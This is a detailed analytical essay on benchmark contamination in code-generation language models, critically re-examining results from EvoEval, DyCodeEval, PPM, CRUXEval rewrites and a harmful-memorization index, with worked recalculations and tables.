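Xia and colleagues give two drops for the Subtle variants, 5.0% and 24.0%, which use the same variant scores but different baselines. The 5.0% is the drop from the models' scores on all 164 HumanEval problems, and the 24.0% is the drop from their scores on the first 100, which served as seeds. Models generally do better on those 100 problems than on the full set.

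Suppose a model solves 75 of the 100 seeds but only 23 of the other 64 problems. Its HumanEval score is 98 out of 164, or 59.8%. If it then solves 57 of the 100 Subtle variants, its score seems to have dropped by only about 5%. But compared with the 75 seeds it solved, it has lost 18 problems, a drop of 24%. The first comparison understates the drop because the seeds are easier for the model than the other 64 problems. Easier seeds probably also explain why Gemma 7B scored 31.7% on HumanEval and 40.0% on Subtle, since reversing a requirement or replacing a constant is unlikely to make problems easier.

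The matched figure is the informative one because it compares problems of roughly equal difficulty, with the same test inputs, that differ in one small detail. But it is an average over 51 models, and the best models' scores must have dropped less. GPT-4 Turbo solved 82 of the 100 Subtle variants, so even if it had solved every seed, its matched drop would be 18%. The maximum for Claude 3 Opus is 19%.

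The 24.0% figure is the study's best evidence that models relied on familiar problems, but it does not show that HumanEval had leaked. Xia and colleagues point out that many of its problems are simple variations on common exercises, so a model may have learned the usual program from other code and reproduced it despite the changed requirement. Some variants are also unclear, like the bank account that "starts with one balance". To measure how much of the drop occurs without a leak, the researchers would have needed to make the same small changes to problems the models could not have seen.

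Xia and colleagues compare the other four meaning-changing sets only with all of HumanEval. If the seeds of those sets are also easier than average, the matched drops are larger than the published ones. Anyone can calculate these matched drops from the EvoEval repository, which contains the seed records and the programs that more than 50 models wrote for the variants and for HumanEval.

### Instruction-tuned and base models

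Xia and colleagues found that small changes to the problems lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models more than those of base models. A base model has learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good answers to them, often including programming exercises. On Subtle, instruction-tuned models dropped by 7.6% on average and base models by less than 1%. Instruction-tuned models also dropped by 3.4% on Verbose and 4.0% on Concise, which only reword the problems, while base models improved by 0.5% and 2.1%.

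The effects of rewording are small when counted in problems. Phind-CodeLlama, an instruction-tuned model with 34 billion parameters, solved 116 of the 164 HumanEval problems. For a model at that level, a 3.4% drop means four fewer problems solved, and a 4.0% drop means between four and five fewer. The base version of Code Llama 13B solved 70. From that score, a 0.5% gain is a third of a problem, and a 2.1% gain is one and a half problems.

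Almost all the instruction-tuned models scored lower on the reworded problems, which makes the direction of the change more believable than its size. But the models were all tested on the same 164 reworded descriptions, so one bad description could make many of them fail the same problem.

Xia and colleagues take the difference as a sign that instruction-tuned models overfitted to HumanEval's exact descriptions. That fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+ than on newer contest problems. But a simpler explanation is that the instruction-tuned models solved more problems to begin with, so more of their passes could turn into failures. Suppose that rewording turns 6% of any model's passes into failures and 6% of its failures into passes. A model that solved 116 problems then loses about seven and gains about three, a net drop of 3.5%. A model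 that solved 70 loses about four and gains between five and six, a net rise of about 2%. These results are close to the published averages, even though neither model in the example has overfitted. The equal rates are a simplification, since a failed problem is usually harder and so less likely to become a pass. Even so, the gap between the groups is weak evidence of overfitting until someone compares base and instruction-tuned models with similar starting scores.

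The Subtle result has another weakness, because Xia and colleagues compared both groups' scores with their scores on all of HumanEval, which is harder than the seed problems. The base models' drop of less than 1% therefore does not show that the changes hardly affected them. Compared with their scores on the seeds alone, base models probably dropped too, and the gap between the groups could be larger or smaller than the published one.

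### Which models changed places

EvoEval's problems separated strong models better than the original HumanEval problems did. The top five models on HumanEval were within 10% of one another, while the average difference between them on EvoEval's sets was over 20%. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tied on HumanEval but showed different strengths on EvoEval. GPT-4 solved 13 more of the Creative problems and 11 more of the Combine problems, and Claude solved five more of the Subtle ones.

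Xia and colleagues describe the changes in rank as drastic, which is true of individual sets and of some models in the middle of the table. OpenChat, a seven-billion-parameter model, ranked 12th on HumanEval and 38th on Tool Use. The overall order hardly changed at the top. The first four models on HumanEval were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder 33B. The same four led the overall ranking, with the first two swapped.

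Comparing models gives better evidence of overfitting than the average drop does, because models tested on the same variants face the same added difficulty. Magicoder-S-CL, a small model fine-tuned on synthetic exercises, solved six more HumanEval problems than Claude 2.1 but fewer on all five rewritten sets, by 2 to 16 problems out of 100. This is one pair picked from many, and a difference of two problems could easily be chance. But if Magicoder-S-CL's HumanEval score had reflected general programming skill, the model should have stayed ahead on at least some of the rewritten sets.

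Training on similar rewrites can also move a model up the ranking. WizardCoder 33B v1.1 solved 121 HumanEval problems and Phind-CodeLlama solved 116. WizardCoder's lead was much larger on Difficult, 48 to 22, but Phind-CodeLlama led on Combine, 25 to 20. Xia and colleagues attribute part of WizardCoder's lead on Difficult to its training data, which its developers made with Evol-Instruct, a similar rewriting method.

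### Merged problems and plain chains

Each Combine variant merges two seed problems, or parents, so the researchers could check whether a model that had solved both parents also solved the merged problem. GPT-4 had solved both parents of 93 of the 100 variants, and it solved 50 of those 93, or 53.8%. By the same measure, GPT-4 Turbo solved 48.1% and Claude 3 Opus 43.2%. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 had the lowest rate of the eight models compared, at 29.0%.

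Xia and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine ideas that they can handle separately. But many merged problems contain logic that neither parent had, and they may need only part of each parent. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) solved 36.9% of the merged problems when it had solved both parents, and 26% (nine of 35) when it had failed at least one. If solving the parents makes so little difference, much of the difficulty must come from parts of the merged problem that were in neither parent.

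The second composition test, Combine-Naive, consists of 1,074 chains of two HumanEval functions, B(A(x)), with no added logic. GPT-4 had solved both functions separately for 1,018 of the chains, and it solved 766 of those (75.2%). This is much better than its 53.8% on merged problems, so added logic explains a good part of Combine's difficulty, at least for GPT-4.

The other models' results are odd. GPT-4 Turbo solved 47.2% of the chains whose functions it had solved, and Claude 3 Opus solved 45.1%, about the same as their results on the merged problems. DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5, a far weaker model, solved 62.0%, though it seems unlikely to have been better at putting two functions together.

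One possible cause is how the researchers built the chains. They paired functions at random and checked only that the first function's output has the type that the second takes. In the chain that adds two integers and then multiplies the odd digits of the sum, the second function takes a positive integer, but the sum can be zero or negative, and the description doesn't cover that case. A model that adds its own check for such inputs could fail where a model that copies both functions unchanged passes.

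The chains are also far from independent. The 1,074 problems reuse the functions of a benchmark of only 164 problems, so a model that misreads one connecting phrase may fail dozens of chains. Before using a set like this to rank models, a builder should check which functions account for the failures.

### Splitting solved problems in two

The opposite test, Decompose, splits each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the 50 originals. It solved both halves of 37 of these, or 78.7%, and only one half of the other ten. If GPT-4 had worked out the original problems, it should have been able to solve both halves. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may recall solutions from their training data and be unable to apply the ideas in them to smaller tasks.

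The 78.7% sounds low mainly because it counts only the problems where GPT-4 solved both halves. The 47 solved problems have 94 halves, and GPT-4 solved 84 of them, or 89.4%. If its failures were spread at random over the halves, it would be expected to solve both halves of 79.9% of the problems (0.894 × 0.894). That is between 37 and 38 of the 47 problems, and the actual number is 37.

Failing one in ten new short problems is not unusual for a model that failed 18% of HumanEval. GPT-4 also wrote the halves, so some of the failures may come from faulty problems. The result therefore gives no particular reason to believe that GPT-4 had memorised the originals.

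The same calculation works for all eight models tested. In the table, the "expected" column is the square of the share of halves each model solved.

| Model | Originals solved, of 50 | Halves of those solved | Both halves, expected | Both halves, actual | Halves of failed originals solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47 | 84 of 94 (89%) | 80% | 79% | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39 | 67 of 78 (86%) | 74% | 74% | 14 of 22 (64%) |
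| Claude 3 Opus | 39 | 63 of 78 (81%) | 65% | 67% | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 51 of 66 (77%) | 60% | 58% | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 33 | 50 of 66 (76%) | 57% | 55% | 25 of 34 (74%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28 | 42 of 56 (75%) | 56% | 57% | 33 of 44 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 27 | 44 of 54 (81%) | 66% | 67% | 29 of 46 (63%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 19 | 32 of 38 (84%) | 71% | 68% | 38 of 62 (61%) |

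The last column allows a better test of the memorisation explanation. A model that works out a problem can handle its parts, so it should do better on the halves of problems it solved than on the halves of problems it failed. If it recalls the solution instead, its success is weak evidence that it can handle the parts. Across all eight models, solving the original was associated with solving the halves, with success rates of 82% on the halves of solved problems and 69% on the halves of failed ones.

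For four of the models, though, there was almost no difference. ChatGPT solved 77% of the halves of originals it had solved and 76% of the halves of originals it had failed, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 75% of both. Memorisation would produce this result, but it would also occur if most halves were easy and the failures came from unclear wording in a few of them, regardless of the original problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could check whether all the models failed the same halves, and could split some problems published after the models' training. The counts are also small, with only 22 halves of failed originals for Claude 3 Opus and six for GPT-4.

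Ordinary errors on short functions may also account for much of the loss on the B(A(x)) chains. The expected rates in the table, 80% for GPT-4 and 60% for ChatGPT, are close to their actual rates of 75.2% and 59.3% on chains of two functions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus fell about 20 points or more below their expected rates, so something else must have contributed to their losses. The comparison is rough because half of a HumanEval problem is not the same as a whole function in a chain.

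### What the helper functions did

Tool Use has the smallest average drop of the five sets, 4.9 percentage points. The 51 models averaged 53.7% on HumanEval and 48.9% on Tool Use with the helper functions, but only 28.6% on the same Tool Use problems without them. So the new problems were much harder than HumanEval's, and the helpers made up for most of the added difficulty.

The average also combines gains and losses. Twenty of the 51 models, many of them base models, scored higher on Tool Use than on HumanEval. The base version of DeepSeek Coder 33B rose from 50.6% to 63%, while GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each dropped by 17%.

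Helper functions raised the average model's score by 81.3% in relative terms. The increase was 60.4% for instruction-tuned models and 122.0% for base models. Xia and colleagues infer that instruction-tuned models make poorer use of existing functions because their training data consist mostly of self-contained programs. The relative figures exaggerate the gap, since instruction-tuned models scored much higher than base models without the helpers. A 122% rise from a score of 20% is 24 percentage points, and a 60.4% rise from 32% is 19 points.

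In some pairs, the base model overtook its instruction-tuned version once both had the helpers. With them, the base DeepSeek Coder 6.7B scored 55% and the instruction-tuned version 51%, although the instruction-tuned version had been 29 points ahead on HumanEval. A difference in starting scores cannot explain such reversals, which support the training-data explanation better than the averages do. Here the rewritten benchmark also revealed a possible gap in skill unrelated to leaked problems.

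### Models released since early 2024

No one appears to have published EvoEval results for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The project page presents only the original study of 51 models. Later work has mostly used the problems for other purposes. For example, *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025) uses nine of the Difficult problems to study how much energy generated programs consume.

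*EpiCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on synthetic training data, provides the closest thing to an update by testing models from 2024 on EvoEval. The best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, solved 92.1% of HumanEval and an average of 67.6% on the five meaning-changing sets. It beat GPT-4's earlier scores on every set except Creative, but its drop relative to its HumanEval score was 27%, slightly larger than GPT-4's 23%. It also solved 90 of the 100 Subtle variants, so its drop from the matching seed problems was at most 10%. By the end of 2024, small changes to HumanEval problems were no longer much of an obstacle for a good open model.

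Wang and colleagues' own model is relevant to the claim that fine-tuning leads to overfitting. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 380,000 synthetic exercises for single functions. Its score rose 27 percentage points on HumanEval and 23 on the five rewritten sets, so most of the improvement carried over. However, HumanEval and EvoEval were both public by then, so a high score on EvoEval today could also reflect contamination.

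Newer models have been tested on other rewritten problems. *BenchEvolver* reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also score lower on evolved contest problems, but the problems were meant to be harder, so lower scores were the aim. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) tested models on newly generated and altered programs, and found that recent reasoning models generalise surprisingly well and do more than match patterns from their training data. That study tested reasoning about existing code rather than writing new code, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for EvoEval's tasks. Still, its findings make it risky to assume that models of 2026 fail on altered problems for the same reasons as the models of early 2024.

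## Changing the story while keeping the algorithm

EvoEval's largest drops came from rewrites that also made the problems harder, so they provide little evidence about contamination. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, ICML 2025) is designed to change how a problem reads without changing how hard it is. It divides a problem into an algorithm, which determines the difficulty, and a setting, which does not. For example, the same program finds the largest number in a list whether the numbers are temperatures or bank deposits. If only the setting changes, the reference solution and tests remain correct, and a lower score cannot come from a harder algorithm. The approach combines the new story of EvoEval's Creative rewrite with the unchanged program of its Verbose rewrite.

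The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the right output for each input. The tester checks a relation between outputs, for example that a sorting program gives the same result for a list and a shuffled copy of it. In DyCodeEval, the relation is that changing a problem's setting doesn't change its solution.

### Four steps from a seed to a variant

The generator is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of its seed problems gives a string of words separated by commas or spaces and asks for an array of the words. The variant takes four steps:

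1. Propose a scenario. Claude suggests real-world scenarios, starting from fields such as banking, healthcare and education. Its suggestions join a pool and serve as examples in later prompts, until the pool holds 50. The random choice for this seed was a recommendation system.
2. Assign a context to each input. A script infers the type of every input from the values in the tests, because Python programs often don't declare types. Claude then gives each input a role in the scenario. Here the string becomes a user's blog post.
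3. Rewrite the description. Claude fits it to the scenario in one to three sentences. The prompt tells it to keep the constraints and the solution approach, and to leave out example inputs and outputs.
4. Validate the result. Claude answers two yes-or-no questions: whether the old and new descriptions mean the same, and whether the seed's reference solution solves the new problem. If either answer is no, the process starts again.

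In the finished variant, the developer of a recommendation system has to find keywords in social media posts for suggesting connections and events. The function must split a post into words, handle both commas and spaces, and preserve "each distinct word".

That last phrase could mislead a solver. For the post "red, red, blue", the seed's solution returns three words, but a solver that reads "distinct" as "different" would write a program that returns two. The mention of relevant keywords might also lead a model to drop words such as "the". Chen, Pusarla and Ray present this variant as a successful rewrite, but its new setting hints at new requirements.

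Running the old solution on the old tests would not catch this fault, because the solution still passes and only the description is wrong. A builder could give the variant to several strong models. If the models agree on an output that fails the tests, the builder should reread the description.

Chen, Pusarla and Ray manually inspected samples of variants and found that 95% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with their seeds, compared with 83% of those from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, these rates mean about 8 and 28 faulty variants. The paper does not give the sample sizes. A separate 95% figure in the paper measures agreement between two graduate students, who independently judged 60 pairs of seeds and variants and initially disagreed on three.

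Leaving out the examples can also make a problem harder. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026), a paper on turning programming problems into stories, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the original problems with their examples removed. The model's pass@10 fell from 96.2% to 93.3% on HumanEval and from 53.1% to 38.3% on LiveCodeBench. Anyone who uses DyCodeEval's prompt should therefore put the seed's examples back after the rewrite. Renaming the function is also worthwhile, since the old name may be enough to identify the seed.

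### How different the variants are

Chen, Pusarla and Ray compare the wording of DyCodeEval's variants with that of variants made by older, rule-based methods. Their main measure is BLEU-4, which scores how many sequences of one to four words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. DyCodeEval's variants of HumanEval problems score 0.17 against the original problems, compared with 0.69 for PPM, the rule-based method that changed the text most. Two DyCodeEval variants of the same problem score 0.27 against each other, compared with 0.97 for two PPM variants.

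PPM's scores are high because it keeps the original description and adds a sentence that transforms the seed problem's output, for example by adding a random number to every integer (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024). A script applies the same transformation to the reference solution, so no language model has to write a new one. If the number is 7, `vowels_count` must return 10 for `ACEDY` instead of 3.

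PPM's rewrite therefore changes the meaning of the problem, so a memorised program fails. BLEU-4 does not measure this. When scored by the share of variants that need a different program from their seed, PPM gets 100%, while DyCodeEval is designed to score zero. A low BLEU-4 score is also no evidence of quality, because a description of an unrelated task would score low too.

PPM's scores are harder to interpret than DyCodeEval's because its variants contain an extra step. CodeGen-2B, a small model of the time, had a pass@1 of 0.20 on HumanEval. Its score fell to 0.02 on variants that changed the output's value and 0.01 on variants that also changed its type. To check whether the added step caused the drop, Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the models on that step alone. CodeGen-2B scored 0.51 on the steps that changed the value and 0.91 on those that also changed the type. If its success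 on the seed problem and on the added step were independent, it would have scored about 0.10 and 0.18 on the variants, far above its actual scores.

So CodeGen-2B had trouble combining the steps, beyond the difficulty of each step alone. Memorised solutions could explain this, but so could the added sentences, some of which are awkward instructions to change "return values" of one type into another. For CodeGen2-3.7B, a weaker model, the difficulty of the added step may be enough to explain the result. It scored 0.11 on the seeds and 0.13 on the value-changing steps alone. Multiplying these scores gives an expected score of about 0.01 on the variants, and its actual score rounded to zero.

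### The chance of drawing the same setting twice

DyCodeEval can write a new set of variants for every evaluation, so a published set need not be used again. Chen, Pusarla and Ray generated 50 contexts for each of 50 scenarios, which gives N = 50 × 50 = 2,500 settings per seed. To find the chance of a repeat, suppose that each setting is equally likely and that every draw is independent. The first draw cannot repeat anything. The second avoids the first with probability 1 − 1/N, the third avoids both earlier ones with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. For M draws, this gives:

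P(at least one repeat) = 1 − (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (M−1)/N)

With 2,500 settings, the chance that at least two draws match is about 1.8% for 10 draws and 51% for 60. It rises so quickly because any pair of draws can match, and 60 draws form 1,770 pairs.

Two of the formulas printed in the paper contain errors. Theorem 3.1 concerns whether any of M later draws matches the first one. The exact probability that none does is (1 − 1/N)^M, or 99.64% for nine later draws. The paper's derivation leads to a lower bound of exp(−M/(N−1)), which is also 99.64%, but the printed theorem has 1 minus that expression, or 0.36%. Theorem 3.2 gives 1 − exp(−M(M−1)/2N) as an upper bound on the probability of a repeat among all the draws. It is actually a lower bound, because 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x). This error makes little practical difference, since the expression gives 50.7% for 60 draws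 and the exact answer is 51.0%.

If someone generates variants of all 164 HumanEval problems twice, the chance that at least one problem gets the same setting both times is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^164, or 6.4%. The expected number of repeats is 0.07, too few to affect a score. PPM has less room for variation. In a test of 100 further runs, about 60% of its value-changing problems and 30% of its type-changing ones recurred, compared with an expected 4% for DyCodeEval under the assumptions above.

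But these calculations cover only repeated settings. All 2,500 variants of a seed have the same solution, so a model trained on one may recognise the task in another, even if their descriptions share no sentences.

### Planting a leak on purpose

Researchers rarely know what a model's training data contained, so it is hard to check whether a test for contamination works. Chen, Pusarla and Ray therefore contaminated models deliberately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of either HumanEval or MBPP, and compared them with the original models (0%). As the leaked share grew, scores on the leaked benchmark generally rose, while scores on the other benchmark and on the variants stayed fairly level.

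The researchers report some results using their own measure, DyPass@k. It works like pass@k, except that each of the k attempts uses a different variant of the same seed. The table shows both measures for the two Llama models before and after the leak.

| Model | Pass@3, original problems | DyPass@3, variants | Pass@10, original problems | DyPass@10, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
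| Llama-3.2-1B, contaminated | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, contaminated | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The leak raised the smaller model's pass@3 by 60 percentage points on the original problems but did not raise it on the variants. This is good evidence that the new story settings kept the model from using solutions it had memorised this way, because those solutions would still have passed if the model had recognised the problems.

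However, DyPass@3, the score on the variants, fell by about a quarter for both models, which memorisation cannot easily explain. A contaminated model that recognises a seed should do better on its variants, and one that doesn't should do about as well as before. The most likely cause is damage from the fine-tuning. Repeated training on a few hundred short programs can make a model worse at other tasks and its answers less varied. The results fit this explanation, since going from three attempts to ten on the variants adds 9 points to the original 1B model's score but only 4 to the contaminated model's.

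The untouched model can't serve as a control for such damage because it wasn't fine-tuned. Scores on the benchmark that didn't leak stayed level, which suggests that any damage was mild. Fine-tuning the same model for just as long on unrelated exercises and then testing it on the variants would check this directly. If DyPass@3 again fell from 0.17 to about 0.13, the training itself would be responsible. The same check could help explain why fine-tuning the DeepSeek model on 25% of a benchmark lowered its score below its starting point. Chen, Pusarla and Ray suggest that the model had already overfitted to the benchmark and that the extra training disturbed this, but general damage could have the same effect.

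The experiment also used small models and an exact copy of the benchmark. A much larger model, or one whose training data included many rewordings of a problem, might recognize the problem despite the new story, so the result may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

DyPass@k has a weakness as a test of memorisation, because a model needs to solve only one of k variants to succeed. Suppose a model solves 3 of 10 variants of a seed. By the usual formula, with variants in place of attempts, DyPass@3 is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3), or 0.71, but the chance that the model solves all three of three randomly chosen variants is 1 in 120. A model that understands the algorithm should solve it in nearly every setting, so the share of variants solved, which is DyPass@1, is more informative than DyPass@10.

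### What an outlier proves

For models with unknown training data, Chen, Pusarla and Ray looked for outliers. They plotted the pass@1 scores of 12 further models on the seeds against their scores on the variants and fitted a straight line. Most models lay close to it. A contaminated model should lie off the line because it scores higher on the seeds than its score on the variants would predict. The deliberately contaminated models lay off the line, as did one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which fell outside the 95% region for both HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers conclude that it may be contaminated.

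*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen's developers removed major benchmarks from the training data by looking for shared sequences of ten words. This kind of filter misses reworded copies.

But a model can be an outlier without being contaminated. If the region contains 95% of uncontaminated models, the chance that at least one of 12 falls outside it is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the region is a confidence interval for the line, it is narrower, and more uncontaminated models will fall outside it. Chance is a less likely explanation when a model is an outlier on both benchmarks, but the two results aren't independent. Claude wrote both sets of variants in the same style, so a model that does badly on problems written in that style would be an outlier on both.

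Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a base model, so it may well handle wordy business scenarios worse than plain descriptions. Its instruction-tuned version was also among the 12, but Chen, Pusarla and Ray do not single it out. That version should have inherited much of what the base model had memorised. This suggests that the base model is sensitive to wording, although the later training may also have hidden the effect of a leak.

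The method can also miss contamination because it only compares models with each other. If all the models had trained on HumanEval to a similar extent, all their seed scores would be too high, the fitted line would move with them, and no model would be an outlier.

### Changing the program instead of the story

Some benchmarks test whether a model understands existing code. In CRUXEval, for example, the model reads a short Python function and predicts its output for a given input. There is no story to change, so Guan and colleagues change the text of the program while keeping what it does. They do this in five ways:

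- replace the variable names with `var1`, `var2` and so on;
- replace the names with random letters;
- write a number as a sum or difference, such as 7 − 2 for 5;
- turn `for` loops into `while` loops, or the reverse;
- add a condition that is always true, such as "8 > 6 or 8 < 6".

They tested ten models and report that all did significantly worse on the changed programs. The drop depended heavily on the type of change. On CRUXEval, DeepSeek V3 scored 65.8% on the original programs, 63.9% and 63.0% with the two kinds of new names, and 46.7% with rewritten numbers. The other instruction-tuned models also lost less than 3 points from new names, but between 9 and 25 from rewritten numbers.

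Rewriting the numbers in a program hurt the models more than renaming did, even though it changed less of the text. Programs with rewritten numbers had a BLEU similarity to the originals of 0.70, compared with 0.43 and 0.41 for the renamed programs. If the models had relied on memorised programs, the larger changes to the text should have hurt them more. Rewritten numbers also add work, since a model that predicts an output now has to do extra arithmetic. In one program, for instance, the number 0 became 25 + −25. Added difficulty therefore explains these drops better than contamination does.

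Part of the drop also comes from a mismatched baseline, as in EvoEval. Guan and colleagues scored each type of change only on the programs it could alter, but compared the results with the score on all 800 CRUXEval programs. Rewriting numbers affected 455 programs, and changing loops affected 306. Renaming affected 785, so its comparison is nearly fair, and it also adds no steps to the program.

Renaming lowered scores more on TransCoder, a set of 568 programs to translate from Python to Java. All ten models lost between 2 and 18 points. The models may have memorised some of the programs, or the new names may have made the programs harder to understand, since a name such as `var1` gives less information about what a variable contains than a name such as `lists`.

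Guan and colleagues also deliberately contaminated a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning it on CRUXEval for 20 rounds. This roughly tripled its score on the original programs. Its gains were smaller on changed programs, and almost vanished when the changes combined random names, rewritten numbers and different loops. The changes kept each program's correct output the same, so a model that recognised a program could still have answered from memory, and the smaller changes evidently left some programs recognisable.

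### Whether a new setting changes the difficulty

DyCodeEval assumes that a problem's difficulty lies in the algorithm and not in the setting. Other papers still make this assumption. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for code search, rewrites LiveCodeBench problems in the same way and treats the underlying task as unchanged.

Chen, Pusarla and Ray report that pass@1 hardly varied over ten freshly generated sets of variants, which shows that the sets are about equally hard. The variants do seem to be harder than the seeds, however. The six models that they had not contaminated all scored lower on DyPass@3 than on pass@3, by 4 to 11 points and by 7 on average. CodeLlama-13B, for example, scored 0.48 on the seeds and 0.37 on the variants.

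These models may have seen HumanEval before, so memorisation could account for some of the drop. Faulty variants could account for a little, since if 5% of variants are faulty, a model should lose roughly 5% of its score, and the average relative drop was about 17%. The remaining explanation is that the new settings made the problems harder to understand.

A story can raise or lower a model's score. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *PECC*, had a language model add stories to 806 short mathematical problems from the website Project Euler. All ten models they tested scored lower on the story versions at pass@3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, solved 56 problems instead of 66. They also did the reverse, removing the Christmas story from Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles. Without the story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 28.3%, while Claude 3 Haiku's rose from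 37.8% to 41.3%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse after either kind of rewrite, although removing the stories should have helped both models if stories simply made problems harder. Its drop would happen if it had memorized the originals or if the rewriting lost information. Haller and colleagues confirmed that both models had been trained on the Advent of Code puzzles by showing that they could reproduce the puzzle for a given year and day. The other model still improved when the familiar text was removed, so a model can be contaminated and show no drop.

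In StoryCoder, by contrast, stories mostly raised scores. Each story presents the task, its constraints and its examples as parts of one plot. Across 11 models and three benchmarks, pass@10 rose by an average of 18.7% in relative terms. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 50.3% to 56.6% on LiveCodeBench but fell two points on HumanEval.

The size of that gain is a poor measure of the effect of the setting alone. The generator first chose a suitable type of algorithm and wrote the story around it, so the story could contain a hint. Half of the ten attempts also included the original description. The attempts used five different stories, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, as in DyPass@10.

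A second experiment by Jang and colleagues is more informative because it compares stories with other stories. The generator normally chose the genre itself, often a fantasy adventure or a mathematical mystery. When the researchers imposed an unsuitable genre, such as a legal or memorial text, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved fewer problems. The task was meant to stay the same, so the choice of genre can affect difficulty, unless the unsuitable genres also led to more faulty descriptions.

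A builder can look for this effect by writing about ten variants of each seed, all solvable by the same program, and running a model several times on each. If the model always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth, the tenth probably has a fault or a misleading setting, and someone should read it before counting the model's failures on it as evidence of contamination.

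## Changing one rule to see whether the model repeats the old solution

DyCodeEval changes a problem's story, but the original program still solves it. A tester can instead change one rule and keep the wording almost the same, so that the original program gives wrong answers. Those answers are predictable, so the tester can check whether the model's code produces them instead of treating every failure as evidence that the model repeated the old solution.

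Karmakar and colleagues made 20 changes of this kind by hand, and EvoEval's Subtle set contains 100. In *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied the design to all 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench and all 378 in MBPP+, an edition of MBPP with about 35 times as many tests. The index described below comes from their 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*.

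### Writing the code before the description

EvoEval's generator writes a new description and then solves it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues work in the other direction:

1. GPT-5 changes the logic of the seed's reference solution. Renaming variables does not count.
2. GPT-5 edits the seed's description to fit the new code, changing as few words as it can.
3. A judge model rates whether the description matches the code and whether the variant is as hard as the seed.
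4. A script runs the new solution on the variant's tests. The MBPP+ variants keep the seeds' test inputs, and the new solution supplies the expected outputs.
5. Four programmers rate the variants by the same criteria as the judge. A variant goes back to step 1 unless a majority accepts it.

The programmers accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ variants and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench variants at the first attempt, and sent back about 9 and 58 respectively. They rated 91% of the MBPP+ variants and 79% of the BigCodeBench variants as equal in difficulty to their seed problems. The rest were split almost evenly between easier and harder, at 10% and 11% for BigCodeBench.

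One MBPP+ seed problem is to convert a number to binary, so that 8 yields `1000`. The variant reverses the order of the bits, so that 8 yields `0001`. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved the seed and failed the variant, even though the variant's description includes the new example, which shows that the old program no longer works.

Writing the code first guarantees a solution that runs, but its outputs may not make sense. The new reference solution drops the first two characters of Python's binary notation and reverses the rest. For −5, which Python writes as `-0b101`, it drops the minus sign and the 0 and returns `101b`. If the reused inputs include a negative number, every sensible program fails. GPT-5's review of the variant listed the assumption of non-negative numbers only as an optional clarification. Anyone who reuses old inputs should check the new outputs.

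### The Harmful Memorization Index

The index multiplies two numbers. One is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the programs a model writes for the variants and the old reference solutions. The other is the relative drop from the seeds to the variants, which counts as zero if the model does better on the variants:

index = similarity to the old solutions × relative drop

On BigCodeBench, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick had a similarity of 0.2357 and a relative drop of 0.3953, which gives an index of 0.093.

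Neither a drop in score nor similarity to the old solution is enough alone to show that a model is repeating that solution. A model's score can drop because the variants are harder or unclear, even if its programs look nothing like the old ones. A correct program for a variant can also resemble the old solution, since the two often share most of their code. For example, to return the k smallest numbers in a list instead of the k largest, a programmer only has to replace one function call. Multiplying the two factors gives a low index both to a model that adapts old code correctly and to one that fails with unrelated code.

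Because the index multiplies two averages taken over the benchmark, a model could get a substantial index without repeating any old solution. For example, it could write correct programs that resemble the old solutions for half the variants and unrelated, wrong programs for the other half. The first version of the paper used a different score, which counted similarity to the old solution only where it exceeded similarity to the new one. That comparison is worth keeping alongside the index.

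Chen, Zhang and colleagues calculate the index only for models that solve at least 50 seeds and at least 10% of the benchmark, because a low seed score inflates the relative drop.

### What rewording alone costs

GPT-5's edits change the wording of a problem as well as its logic. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the researchers also had GPT-5 reword each seed problem without changing its task, solution or tests. They ran six Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the original problems, the reworded ones and the ones with changed logic.

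| Benchmark | Mean relative drop, reworded seeds | Mean relative drop, one rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (six models) | 0.000 | 0.118 |
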